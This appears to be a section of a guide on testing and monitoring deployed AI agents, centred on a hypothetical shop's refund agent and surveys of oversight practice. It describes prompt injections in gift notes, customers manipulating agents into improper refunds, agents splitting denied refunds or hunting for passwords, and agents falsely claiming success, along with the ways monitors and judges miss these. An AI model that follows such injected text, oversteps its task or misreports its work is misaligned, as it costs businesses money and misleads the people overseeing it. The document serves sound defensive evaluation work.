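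They ran every task five times and found low consistency across all the models. Results varied even where they could set a model's temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in how it picks its words. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only slightly on general research tasks and moderately on customer service. The newest models in the study included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so later ones may do better, but a shop shouldn't assume that a more accurate model is also more consistent.

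Rare harm is hard to measure. If an agent's true rate of harm is *h*, the chance that it takes no harmful action in 50 runs is (1 − *h*)⁵⁰. That chance stays above 5% until *h* reaches 5.8%, so 50 clean runs don't rule out a rate of nearly 6%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives roughly the same limit. If the agent handled 2,000 refunds a day, a 6% rate would mean 120 harmful actions daily.

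The shop would need about 3,000 clean runs to bring the upper limit down to 0.1%, and even then it couldn't rule out two harmful refunds a day. Running ten cases five times each gives less information than running 50 different cases. A daily cap on the payment key does more to limit losses from rare, expensive mistakes than a few hundred extra tests.

### Flawed benchmarks

A public benchmark could save the shop some of the work. The company Sierra developed one called τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents on airline and retail tasks. Researchers have found serious faults in τ-bench, and the shop could easily repeat them in its own test set.

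A faulty test can pass an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a task in which a passenger wants a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse. But the grader only checks that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that stops immediately also passes. Such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail ones. The shop's blender case would have the same fault if it checked only the payment account and not the reply.

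Other faults cause agents that did well to be marked as failing. Kirgis and colleagues examined the transcripts of 13 agents on the airline tasks. They used two language models as judges, then checked each task by hand, and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine tasks the official answer contradicted the airline's policy, in eight the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and in eight there were database or grading errors. When the team removed all 25, the average chance of passing a task five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

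Assuming the tasks hadn't changed between the two studies, the original average of 20.8% is well below the 38% that an agent could score by doing nothing. A shop using those scores to choose an agent would have learned very little.

The corrected scores may be slightly too high, since Kirgis and colleagues were looking for tasks that understated the agents' ability. But Rabanser and colleagues report that an earlier team found errors in 24 of the same 50 tasks, which gives some support to the count by Kirgis and colleagues.

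Similar problems affect other benchmarks. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven recorded failures, 4.7% of the total, to broken tasks, including some that sent agents to search engines that no longer worked. Anthropic says that when a capable model fails all 100 attempts at a task, the task is usually broken. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for command-line work, cautions that zero passes could equally mean the task is beyond current agents. Across the 28,801 attempts it covers, 125 tasks had no honest pass.

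The Terminal-Bench records include two controls that the shop could use: running a known correct solution through the grader, and running an empty one. For the refund agent, a person would complete each case by hand with the agent's tools, and the grader should pass the result. The grader should fail an agent that does nothing on every case. The shop could add a third control, an agent that refunds everyone in full, which should fail whenever the customer is due a smaller refund or none.

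### What vendors supply

AWS released its evaluation service for general use on 31 March 2026, according to *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations is now generally available* (2026). It includes 13 built-in evaluators, and customers can add their own judges or write checks in Python or JavaScript. They can also supply reference answers, statements of what the agent should achieve, and the tool calls they expect. The service converts traces from frameworks such as LangGraph and Strands into one format before a model grades them, according to AWS's *Evaluate agent performance with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Evaluations*.

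AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* list two testing features added in May 2026. Batch evaluation replays chosen or past sessions to compare scores before and after a change, and user simulation uses language models to simulate customers in multi-turn conversations.

The built-in evaluators save the shop from writing a judge, but customers can't change their models or prompts, according to AWS's *Built-in evaluators*. The shop can instead run a built-in evaluator's prompt on a model of its choice, but AWS doesn't check how well that model does the job. AWS also offers evaluators from two open-source libraries, DeepEval and AutoEval. It says in *Third-party evaluators* that it has tested and benchmarked its own evaluators, but it makes no claims about the quality of the others. The guide gives no figures for how often any of these evaluators agree with human experts, so the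 shop still has to calibrate them on its own transcripts.

LangSmith stores test sets and runs evaluations before and after release. Anthropic lists several alternatives, including Braintrust, Arize's Phoenix and Langfuse, an open-source product that companies can host themselves. Anthropic advises teams to pick one quickly and focus on the test cases, which seems right, because developers have to write the tests for the shop's refund policy themselves whichever product they use.

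### Quality scores and safety tests

Most built-in evaluators measure quality, meaning how well the agent serves an honest, cooperative customer. Safety tests check how the agent responds when a customer tries to misuse it or a document contains a prompt injection, and whether the agent goes beyond its task on its own. An agent can do well on quality tests and still do badly on safety tests.

Take a customer who talks the agent into refunding a blender that works. AWS's *class BuiltinEvaluator* defines all 13 of the AgentCore evaluators. The last column below is an inference from those definitions:

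| Evaluators | What they score | Would they catch the bad refund? |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence, conciseness, correctness, faithfulness, helpfulness, response relevance | The quality of the reply | Probably not, if the reply is clear and matches what the agent did |
| Goal success rate | Whether the conversation met the user's goals | No, because the customer got what she wanted |
| Refusal | Whether the agent refused or evaded a request | No, and it would flag an agent that rightly said no |
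| Instruction following | How well the agent followed its instructions | Possibly, if they cover this situation |
| Tool selection, tool parameter accuracy | Whether the agent chose the right tool and took the right details from the request | Probably not, since the customer did ask for a refund |
| Harmfulness, stereotyping | Harmful content or generalisations about groups in the reply | No, because the reply is polite |

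Of the 13, only harmfulness and stereotyping measure safety, and both examine what the agent says. None specifically tests for prompt injection or for actions beyond the task. The third-party evaluators add little here. DeepEval's can usefully detect leaked personal information, and AutoEval's "Security" checks whether a response is malicious. Neither of these checks would catch an agent that wrongly refunded $400 for a $40 kettle and confirmed it in a polite email.

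Checks on tool calls can also miss harmful actions. Classmethod's *I tried the batch evaluation (Preview) of AgentCore Evaluations* describes an option that passes an agent if it makes the expected calls in the right order, even if it makes other calls in between. This allows a harmless extra lookup, but it would also pass an agent that refunded a stranger along the way. To catch this, the shop can write a code check that fails any run with an unexpected refund.

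Kirgis and colleagues show that models of similar quality can differ widely in safety. In 13 of the airline tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the rules, and the researchers used a judge to count improper refunds, credits and upgrades. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same on reliably completing tasks, but customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into a violation. Both models are old and 13 tasks is a small sample, but a gap that large matters to any business that issues refunds. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, which didn't include deliberate attacks, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, though recent models committed far fewer violations overall.

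Some vendors supply tools for red teaming, which means attacking an agent on purpose. Strands Agents keeps these tools separate from the evaluators that score an agent on cooperative input. A developer can generate attacks or write them by hand, and a judge decides whether each one succeeded. Strands Agents' *Red teaming* advises developers to keep successful attacks as test cases for later versions, and warns them not to treat a clean result as proof of safety. Strands Agents has labelled the feature experimental. According to Strands Agents' *Harmfulness Evaluator*, its ordinary harmfulness evaluator only gives a yes-or-no grade on whether a response contains harmful content.

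MLflow's *Red-Teaming Your LLM Application* builds a set of attacks on an assistant that handles orders and returns and is told not to share customers' details or reveal its instructions. The example assistant has no tools, so an attack can only make it say something wrong. The shop would have to add attacks that target the actions its own agent can take.

The shop could write three groups of test cases. To test for misuse, a customer could claim that a working blender is broken, or keep demanding an exception. To test for prompt injection, a gift note could announce a new policy allowing $400 refunds. To test for actions beyond the task, the shop could deny a $180 refund and check whether the agent splits it into two $90 refunds, or give the agent a lookup tool that fails and check whether it searches for another password. In most of these cases, code can determine whether the attack worked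 by checking the payment account and the list of tool calls.

The shop should run these attacks once with its outer controls on and once with them off. If the agent requests the $400 refund and the policy engine blocks it, the shop loses no money but learns that the model follows instructions in gift notes and that only one rule is protecting the shop.

### Why a model's safety tests don't cover the agent

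Model providers often test whether a model will help with requests that are harmful in themselves, such as building a weapon. Testing the model alone can't cover an action like refunding $90 for a supposedly broken blender, which is harmful only if, say, the blender works or the shop's policy forbids the refund.

Tools also give attackers new ways to manipulate an agent. A model provider may have tested its model against prompt injections in web pages and code files, but it has not tested them in the shop's gift-note field or the text its order lookup returns. Each added tool can also make an existing one more dangerous. If an agent that can read customer records also gets an email tool that can write to anyone, it could send hundreds of customers' addresses to a stranger.

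The harness also affects the results. Anthropic evaluates an agent's model and harness together. Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose partly because of a different harness. A harness that shortens long conversations might also drop the sentence in the shop's instructions that forbids refunds without a photograph, and testing the model alone would not reveal this.

Model tests still help the shop choose a model. Kirgis and colleagues used the same simple harness for every model on the airline tasks, so the differences in how easily customers persuaded them came largely from the models. A model that resists manipulation in one setting is probably a better choice for another. But the shop can't assume that attacks will succeed at the same rate in its own setting. If a provider reports that 0.1% of attacks succeeded against its model in coding tasks, the rate for gift notes could be lower or many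 times higher, and the shop can only find out by writing test gift notes and running its agent on them.

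## How are running agents monitored?

Tests before release cover only the complaints that the shop thought to include. Once real customers use the refund agent, the shop has to notice what its tests missed, work out what happened and stop it from happening again. For all of this it needs traces, the time-ordered records of individual runs. (The shop's figures are again illustrative.)

### A trace of one refund

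A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, with its start time, its duration, whether it failed and which larger operation it belongs to. The span for the whole run contains the spans for the model calls and tool calls, and a tool's span can contain others, such as the request to the payment company. The trace for the $40 kettle might look like this:

```
invoke_agent refund_agent        7.8 s   4,400 tokens in, 265 out, $0.017
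  chat example-model             1.4 s     900 in,  40 out
  execute_tool look_up_order     0.2 s   4417 -> kettle, $40, 6 days ago
  chat example-model             1.6 s   1,050 in,  45 out
  execute_tool issue_refund      0.9 s   4417, $40 -> paid
    POST payment company         0.8 s
  chat example-model             2.0 s   1,150 in, 120 out
  execute_tool send_email        0.3 s   "Your $40 is on its way" -> sent
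  chat example-model             1.3 s   1,300 in,  60 out
```

Tokens are the fragments of text that model providers count and charge for. The input grows with each call because the program resends the whole conversation. The cost is based on prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

If the customer complains that her money never arrived, developers can see in the trace that the payment company accepted the refund. If the agent had refunded $400, the trace would show that the model had read the gift note in the order lookup result just before issuing the refund. The trace can't show why the model believed the note, because it records the text going in and out of the model but not the computation in between.

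A trace also leaves out any operation that the code doesn't report. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open-source standard for recording what software does, asks developers to add spans for any tool calls that automatic recording misses. If the shop forgets to do this for its refund function, it will pay refunds that don't appear in the trace. OpenTelemetry (2026) warns in a blog post that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The shop can tell which by comparing the day's refund spans with the refunds in its payment account.

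### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common names for these records, including the span names above, so a developer can change monitoring products with less rewriting. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers the span for the whole run, which can also include the agent's version. The version helps the shop find out whether a problem began with its latest change.

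The conventions leave much of the useful detail optional. For the refund tool's span, they specify:

| Field | Value in the kettle run | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | execute_tool | Required |
| Error type | None | Required if the operation failed |
| Tool name | issue_refund | Recommended |
| Tool call identifier | A unique code | Recommended if available |
| Arguments | Order 4417, $40 | Opt-in |
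| Result | Paid | Opt-in |

If the developer records only the required and recommended fields, a $400 refund would look the same as a $40 one, and neither would show an error, since the tool worked both times. The developer also has to opt in to recording the model's instructions, the customer's messages and the agent's replies.

The conventions are still marked "Development", and their field names can change. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.37 renamed the field that identifies the model provider, so a dashboard that searches for the old name could miss newer runs. Datadog's *OpenTelemetry News* (2026) reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found no official release there as of 21 August, and Datadog's monthly summaries up to October don't mention one.

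Products that claim to follow the conventions may not follow them. Groves (2026), an engineer at Datadog, describes teams that believed they were sending data in the 1.37 format but were sending an older or non-standard one. One likely reason is that OpenTelemetry says existing recording software should keep using the old format until the developer opts in to the new one. The shop should therefore run a test refund and check the raw spans before relying on a dashboard.

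### Personal data and who can read it

Useful traces contain personal data. A customer's complaint may include her name, her address and a photograph of her kitchen, and the order lookup adds more. OpenTelemetry considers instructions, messages and outputs sensitive, and tells the makers of recording software not to capture them by default. Developers who need this content can record it directly on the spans, which OpenTelemetry considers suitable for testing before release, or store it separately and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage in production if the data is sensitive or the volume is a concern, because the developer can then restrict access to the content without restricting access to timings and errors.

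The text that identifies a customer is often also needed to investigate what an agent did. If a shop didn't keep a gift note, for example, nobody can establish that the note manipulated the agent. The shop can reduce this conflict between privacy and investigation by recording a few facts as separate fields, such as the refund amount, the item's price and whether the identity check ran. Code could then catch a $400 refund for a $40 kettle even if the shop stored nothing the customer wrote.

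Masking names and addresses also helps, but the shop should give each one its own consistent label, such as "address A" or "address B". If every address becomes "[address]", a reviewer can't see that the agent gave the customer her neighbour's address.

The shop could also evaluate each run straight away, keep the text of suspicious runs for 30 days and delete the rest after seven. The conventions include a standard way to record an evaluator's score and explanation, though the explanation may quote the customer. If a complaint arrived on the tenth day about a run whose text had been deleted, the shop would have little evidence to investigate. Some developers are also legally required to keep logs for longer.

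The products the shop uses determine who else can read the traces. If it runs a framework and stores the traces on its own servers, only its staff can read the complete traces, but the model provider still receives the content of every model call. If it uses a hosted tracing product, that product's vendor also gets a copy. With Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic both provides the model and stores the session log.

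Tools that analyse traces can send them to another company. LangSmith Engine, LangChain's product for finding failures, uses language models to read traces. According to ZenML's *Building LangSmith Engine* (2026), it uses Anthropic's Claude Opus to coordinate the work and cheaper models such as Claude Haiku to screen traces. A shop whose agent runs on an OpenAI model could therefore also be sending its customers' complaints to Anthropic's models.

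Customers may be able to avoid this by using their own model providers, an option LangChain now describes. LangChain's product page *Helping top teams ship great agents* ruled out using one's own model with Engine, so the shop should check which arrangement applies to its account before it turns Engine on.

### What happens after recording

Products can do much of the work that follows, but most steps still need a person with the authority to decide. In the shop, the work might divide like this:

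| Step | What software can do | What a named person has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Select runs by rule or at random | Decide which runs to check every time |
| Online evaluation | Apply code checks and a model as judge | Define a bad refund and check the judge's grades |
| Clustering | Group similar failures and rank them | Decide which groups matter |
| Alerts | Send a message when a rule or threshold is broken | Be on duty and answer |
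| Review | Put the most suspicious runs first | Decide whether a refund was wrong |
| Stopping | Block a tool or revoke a key on command | Give the command, and later allow a restart |
| Reversal | Cancel a pending refund, if the shop wrote a function for it | Decide whether to ask a customer for money back |
| New test case | Copy the failed run into the test set | State the correct result |

### Sampling and false alarms

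Online evaluation scores an agent's real runs after release. Code checks take little compute, so developers can apply them to every run. The shop could flag any refund larger than the item's price, a second refund for the same order, or a reply that promises a refund when the payment account shows none. A model can judge less clear-cut cases, but this takes more compute because the model has to read the trace.

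Suppose the agent now handles 10,000 runs a day, and 20 of them are harmful. The judge catches 90% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful runs | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless runs | 499 | 9,481 | 9,980 |
| Total | 517 | 9,483 | 10,000 |

Only 18 of the 517 alarms, or about 3.5%, are real. Even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones because so many runs are harmless. At two minutes each, reviewing the alarms would take 17 hours a day. For half of the alarms to be real, the judge could wrongly flag no more than 18 harmless runs, or 0.18% of them.

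A second check on the 517 flagged runs would help. If it kept 90% of the real alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 16 real and 25 false alarms would remain, so 39% of the remaining alarms would be real. This assumes the checks make unrelated mistakes. A second judge reading the same conversation would probably repeat many of the first judge's mistakes, so the second check should use different evidence, such as the warehouse's record of returned goods.

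The shop could save money by having the judge read a random 5% of runs, or 500 a day. On average, one of those runs would be harmful, and on about 36% of days none would be. The judge would raise about 26 alarms a day, of which on average fewer than one would be real. Random sampling works poorly for rare harm but well for common problems. If a tenth of the agent's replies were rude, the sample would contain about 50 of them.

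A better plan is to apply the code checks to every run and have the judge read every refund above $100, plus a random sample of the rest to catch problems nobody anticipated. The shop should also keep traces of runs the judge doesn't read, within its privacy limits. If it stored only 5% of its traces, it would probably have no record of the run a customer complained about.

### How well monitors perform

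A 90% catch rate with 5% false alarms is optimistic for failures that produce no error. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by agents built on eight models. The agents failed in 1,730 runs and claimed success in 616 of those, for example by announcing a refund that wasn't in the database.

Advani had five language models judge a sample of these runs, using several sets of instructions. The judges were scored by AUROC, the chance that a monitor ranks a random failure as more suspicious than a random success. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. No judge scored above 0.65, even when given the full task specification. A simple classifier trained on the wording of labelled runs scored 0.83. Monitors do badly when they infer success from how a run looks instead of checking what it changed.

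Advani also reports that, when each flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of the false claims and the best judge only 13%. That comparison exaggerates the gap. The published precision and recall figures imply that false claims made up about 7% of the runs in the classifier's test but about 45% in the judge's. Flagging 10% of the runs in the judge's test can catch at most about 22% of the false claims. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false claims are, so the classifier's lead on that measure is better evidence.

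The shop would need labelled runs of its own before it could use such a classifier, because the score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained the classifier on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. At the 10% setting, half of the runs it flagged were false alarms. That share would probably be higher for the shop, because harmful runs are much rarer in its example than false claims were in that test.

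Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a monitor that doesn't need examples of failure. It compares a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, with those from successful runs. On simulated airline and retail tasks, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.64 for ranking runs by length. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, 25% of its alarms would be real if 5% of runs failed, and 6% would be real if 1% of runs failed. Those figures imply that it caught about 63% of failures. At the shop's rate of 20 harmful runs in 10,000, only about 1% of its alarms would be real.

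The agent in that test used a small open model and failed about 90% of its runs, so the results may not carry over to a stronger agent. Developers who call a commercial model through its provider's API also usually can't see the model's activations. But Naagarajan and Streif advise using the scores to decide which runs people should review first, not to replace the review, and that advice applies to the other monitors too.

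Another way to save money is to run a cheap monitor on every step and call a judge only when something looks suspicious. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) simulated this design with a hypothetical judge that had a 90% chance of detecting a failure, and it found 82% as many failures as calling that judge on every step. The figure fell to 43% when the simulation used a real judge's measured performance, so a plan that relies on an assumed detection rate can be wrong by about a factor of two.

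Even a measured catch rate can mislead if the monitor also flags correct runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs and gave a judge only the request and the final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs. It saw the same text as for the correct runs, so it couldn't have detected the faults and must have been flagging the correct runs just as often. The shop should therefore test a monitor on both faulty runs and their correct versions, then subtract the flag rate on the correct runs from the rate on the faulty ones.

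### Grouping failures with LangSmith Engine

Reviewing alarms one at a time wastes effort if many have the same cause. LangSmith Engine groups failures into named issues and ranks them by severity. It first audits a customer's past traces, then scans new ones on a schedule. According to LangChain's *Find and fix your agent's failures with LangSmith Engine*, Engine diagnoses the cause of each issue, proposes a fix, and creates an evaluator to detect the problem if it comes back. If a closed issue returns, Engine reopens it. With access to the customer's code, it can also submit the fix for the team to review and merge.

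Distributional, whose co-founder appears in TWIML AI's *How to Find the Agent Failures Your Evals Miss with Scott Clark* (2026), also looks for patterns. It turns each trace into a list of numbers and groups similar traces, which can reveal failures that nobody had written an evaluator for.

If twelve bad refunds all followed the same sentence in a gift note, a reviewer could deal with them together. Engine looks for such recurring issues, but a single leak of the customer list could be worse than any of them. According to VentureBeat, the signals it monitors include explicit errors, failed evaluations, anomalies in traces, negative feedback and unusual behaviour. A customer who talks the agent into refunding a working blender may produce none of these, so Engine would probably need an evaluator based on the shop's own refund policy to detect the problem.

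LangChain says that a newer version of Engine is more than twice as good as the earlier version at identifying important issues on the company's internal benchmarks. Customers can't tell from this comparison how many issues Engine misses.

*TRAIL* (2025) tested automated diagnosis on 148 traces in which people had marked the errors, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Current models are probably better, but part of the difficulty will remain because most failed runs don't have one obvious mistake. Naagarajan and Streif found more than one marked error in 81% of the 143 TRAIL traces they examined.

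Engine reads text written by strangers, so a gift note that manipulated the refund agent could conceivably also influence Engine as it diagnoses that agent. The person who reviews Engine's proposed changes therefore needs to read the proposed code and not just its summary.

### Alerts, stopping and reversal

How an alert reaches people should depend on how certain and urgent it is. A refund of ten times the item's price should trigger a phone call, while possible problems that the judge flags can wait in a queue. A reviewer with two hours a day can read 60 of the 517 flagged runs, so the shop should start with those that have the most money at stake and the highest scores. Naagarajan and Streif also recommend keeping alerts in the audit trail. Otherwise someone could use a monitor to find failed runs and quietly discard them.

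At two o'clock on a Saturday morning, a code check reports three refunds of $400 for $40 kettles. The person on duty could respond as follows:

1. She blocks the refund tool and leaves the order lookup running. If the tool is behind AgentCore's policy engine, a new rule takes effect within seconds. If she can't tell how the money is leaving, she revokes the payment key, which stops every route that uses it.
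2. She holds any paused runs. A refund waiting for approval may have the malicious gift note in its saved state, and would carry on from there when it resumed.
3. She suspends the automatic deletion of traces.
4. She looks for other victims of the same attack. Searching for the note's wording will miss variations, so she also compares every recent refund in the payment account with the price of the item.
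5. She cancels refunds that haven't gone out yet. A manager decides on Monday whether to ask the other customers to return the money.
6. The developers fix the problem and rerun the test set. A named person then decides whether to turn refunds back on.

The shop has to arrange most of this in advance. If only the head of payments can revoke the key and he is asleep, even a fast alert won't save much money.

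Even a quick response comes after the harm has begun. If each of the 20 harmful runs a day overpays a customer by $360, the shop loses $7,200 a day. It loses $21,600 if it takes three days to notice, and about $300 if it takes an hour. But if an agent emails the customer list to a stranger, the shop can't undo the harm, however quickly it notices.

Delaying an action can give monitoring time to prevent harm. If the shop holds each refund for four hours, it can apply its checks, and perhaps have a reviewer examine the run, while the money is still in the account. Most customers would hardly notice, since card refunds often take days to arrive. The same delay would annoy a customer waiting for a reply in a live chat. If the shop can't delay an irreversible action, it needs an approval gate or a hard limit, such as an email tool that can write only to the customer who complained.

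After the incident, the shop should add the case to its test set. LangChain says Engine can pull failing traces into test data, but somebody who knows the refund policy should confirm the correct result. The shop should also replace the shopper's details with invented ones. The Saturday test would start with a $40 kettle and the same gift note, and the agent would pass only if it refunded exactly $40, once. As with its other attack tests, the shop should also run this one with the policy engine switched off.

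## What oversight do deployed agents get in practice?

A shop that did everything described so far would limit what its refund tool can do, have someone approve large refunds, test the agent on realistic complaints and read its traces. Two surveys and two sets of usage data give some idea of how many developers work this way. Most survey respondents keep records of their agents' runs and involve people at some stage, but fewer test systematically. The sources don't show how many business agents need a person's approval before taking actions such as issuing refunds.

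### How far do agents go on their own?

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed picture. It draws on interviews with 20 teams, 14 with agents in production and 6 with agents in a late pilot, and on 306 survey responses from people who build agents. The data were collected between April and November 2025, and the study was released that December and later presented at ICML, a machine-learning conference. Only 111 of the 306 respondents said what stage their system had reached. The main results cover 86 systems in production or pilots, and most individual figures are based on fewer because respondents could skip any question.

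In 68% of 60 deployed systems, the agent could take at most ten steps before it needed input from its user, and in 47% it could take at most four. Prototypes and research systems more often ran for tens of steps or had no limit.

The interviews show how teams restrict their agents so tightly. Sixteen of the 20 teams fix the main sequence of work in advance. One insurance agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model only decides how to carry out each step. Only one team lets its agent explore freely, and that agent works in a sandbox with automated checks on the code it produces.

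Teams also limit what their agents can do. Six allow them only to read data. One of these agents investigates outages, writes a bug report and proposes a plan for engineers to carry out. Three teams use sandboxes or simulated copies of their live systems, and one puts its own layer of functions between the agent and the real tools. Another gives the agent the same access rights as the employee using it, but told the researchers that agents can get around those rights when tools and documents have conflicting permissions.

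Read-only access suits an agent that writes bug reports much better than one that issues refunds. With that restriction, the shop's agent could at most prepare each refund for a clerk to pay, which amounts to an approval gate on all 2,000 refunds a day.

Many deployed agents at least had time to wait for a person. For 66% of 53 systems, developers accepted response times of minutes or longer. It also helps that 52% of 67 systems mainly served the company's own employees. Interviewed teams often released agents internally first, because mistakes did less harm there and colleagues could step in. Another 40% mainly served outside customers, as the shop's agent does.

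Customer-facing agents tend to have long instructions because developers write many of their guardrails into the prompt. *State of AI Engineering*, an April 2026 report by the monitoring company Datadog, suggests that this is common. In March 2026, standing instructions made up 69% of the text that Datadog customers' applications sent to models. These instructions include policies and guidance on tools, but also a good deal unrelated to oversight, and the share is inflated because applications resend them with every call.

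### Who uses frameworks?

Pan and colleagues report that 17 of the 20 interviewed teams wrote their own agent code and called the models directly. This seems to conflict with their survey, in which 61% of deployed systems used a framework and a quarter used LangChain or LangGraph. Fewer than 30 people answered that part of the survey, but the gap is still too large to attribute to chance.

One explanation is that teams start with a framework and replace it as the agent matures. Two of the interviewed teams had done this, including one that began with CrewAI. Teams' main reasons for writing their own code were that it fits the company's systems better, that it avoids relying on a lot of outside software, and that some companies forbid certain libraries.

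The survey gives this explanation little support. The share using a framework was almost the same among deployed systems as among all systems, prototypes included. If teams commonly dropped their framework on the way to production, the deployed share should be lower. (With only 43 answers in total, a modest difference could easily have gone unnoticed.)

A more likely explanation is that the interviews and the survey reached different kinds of developers. Three quarters of the interviewed teams came from late-stage or mature organisations, which can pay engineers to write and maintain an agent loop. The survey went out through a summit, a meetup, an online course and social networks, and probably reached more small teams. Both figures can therefore be right, but neither measures the share of all deployed agents that run on a framework.

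Datadog reports that the share of organisations using an agent framework rose from just over 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% at the start of 2026. It looked for frameworks among the software packages that its customers' services depend on, so the figure doesn't rely on people's memory or their definition of an agent. The figure may include some packages that developers installed but hardly used.

Datadog doesn't specify which organisations make up the total. If many of them build no agents, that alone could explain why 18% is so far below the 61% that Pan and colleagues found among people who build them. Datadog's customers also use cloud services more than companies in general do. The doubling is more informative than the 18% figure itself, because Datadog used the same method at both dates.

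When more developers use frameworks, more of them start from defaults that mostly let tools run without approval. The 17 teams that wrote their own code don't inherit those defaults, but they also don't get ready-made approval middleware. Pan and colleagues didn't measure which group supervises its agents better.

### Recording is more common than testing

LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* covers many more people. The company's public survey received 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. Of the respondents, 57.3% had agents in production, up from 51% in the previous year's survey. Customer service was the most common main use, at 26.5%, so agents like the shop's are well represented.

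| | All respondents | Respondents with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed tracing of steps and tool calls | 62% | 71.5% |
| Offline evaluation | 52.4% | — |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

(The dash marks a figure that LangChain didn't publish.)

Observability means recording what software does so that people can inspect it. Only about 6% of respondents with agents in production had no observability, while 22.8% did no evaluation. So at least 17% kept some record of their agents' runs without evaluating the agents. This makes sense because developers can often turn on tracing with a setting, but they have to write test cases themselves.

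The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed tested even less formally. Fifteen of the 20 had no benchmark set, meaning a collection of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring after release, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions of the agent. Of the other five, one built its set from scratch with labels from experts, and four adapted existing material such as logs and support tickets.

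The 52.4% who told LangChain they do offline evaluation is about twice the share of interviewed teams that had a benchmark set. The interviews covered only twenty teams, too few to conclude much from the difference, and the two studies may have counted different things. For example, a developer who reruns a dozen saved complaints before each release could reasonably tell LangChain that she does offline evaluation, but an interviewer might not have counted those complaints as a benchmark set.

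Some teams had good reasons for not having a test set. Regulated industries have little public data, and two teams spent months collecting and labelling cases. Mistakes by an agent that handles insurance may go unnoticed until a claim loses money or a patient's approval is late. The shop can build a test set more easily because it has old complaints to draw on and a payment account to check. If it relied on A/B tests instead, it would discover the agent's mistakes while serving customers and handling their money.

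People do much of the checking. Of 31 survey respondents, 74% used some form of human evaluation, 52% used models to evaluate outputs and 42% used fixed rules. In LangChain's survey, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used a model as judge. All the interviewed teams that used a model as judge also used human review, sending low-confidence answers to experts and checking a random sample of the rest.

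*Measuring Agents in Production* reports in its abstract that 74% of teams "depend primarily on human evaluation". The survey doesn't support "primarily", because respondents could tick every method they used and weren't asked which one mattered most. There were also only 31 respondents, so even if they had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 57% to 86%.

Respondents' ranking of their concerns isn't good evidence that developers neglect oversight. Only 3% ranked governance first among five areas, while 38% chose core technical performance, but with 29 answers, 3% is one person. The questionnaire also put explainability, bias and accountability under governance, reliability under technical performance, and testing and security under a third heading. A developer who worried about wrong refunds would probably have ranked technical performance first, because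 it included reliability.

In the interviews, teams said they put output quality and correctness ahead of security, and they mostly relied on restrictions such as read-only access to keep their agents safe. Yet 69% of the surveyed systems retrieved confidential data, which a read-only agent can still leak. Bigger companies seem more concerned about security. In LangChain's survey, 24.9% of respondents at companies with more than 2,000 employees named it as an obstacle to production, second only to quality.

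### How often do people approve actions automatically?

Surveys depend on what developers choose to report. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws instead on records of how people used Claude Code and on almost a million tool calls made through the company's API, which lets developers call Claude from their own programs.

When Anthropic collected this data on Claude Code sessions, users had to approve each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. According to Anthropic's account of building auto mode, users who still answered the prompts accepted 93% of them. The figure in Anthropic's later data was 97%.

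Anthropic thinks users come to trust the tool as they gain experience, though it notes that some may be setting it up the way they like. Selection could also explain part of the rise. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing to skip approvals from the start.

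Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users had moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in. It argues that people can oversee an agent well without approving every action, as long as they can intervene when it matters.

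This is a reasonable way to supervise a coding agent, because a programmer can often undo a bad edit. It would work badly for refunds. The refund in the trace of the kettle complaint took 0.9 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to interrupt. The interruptions may also have had little to do with safety, since none of the five most common reasons for them was specifically about preventing harm. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%).

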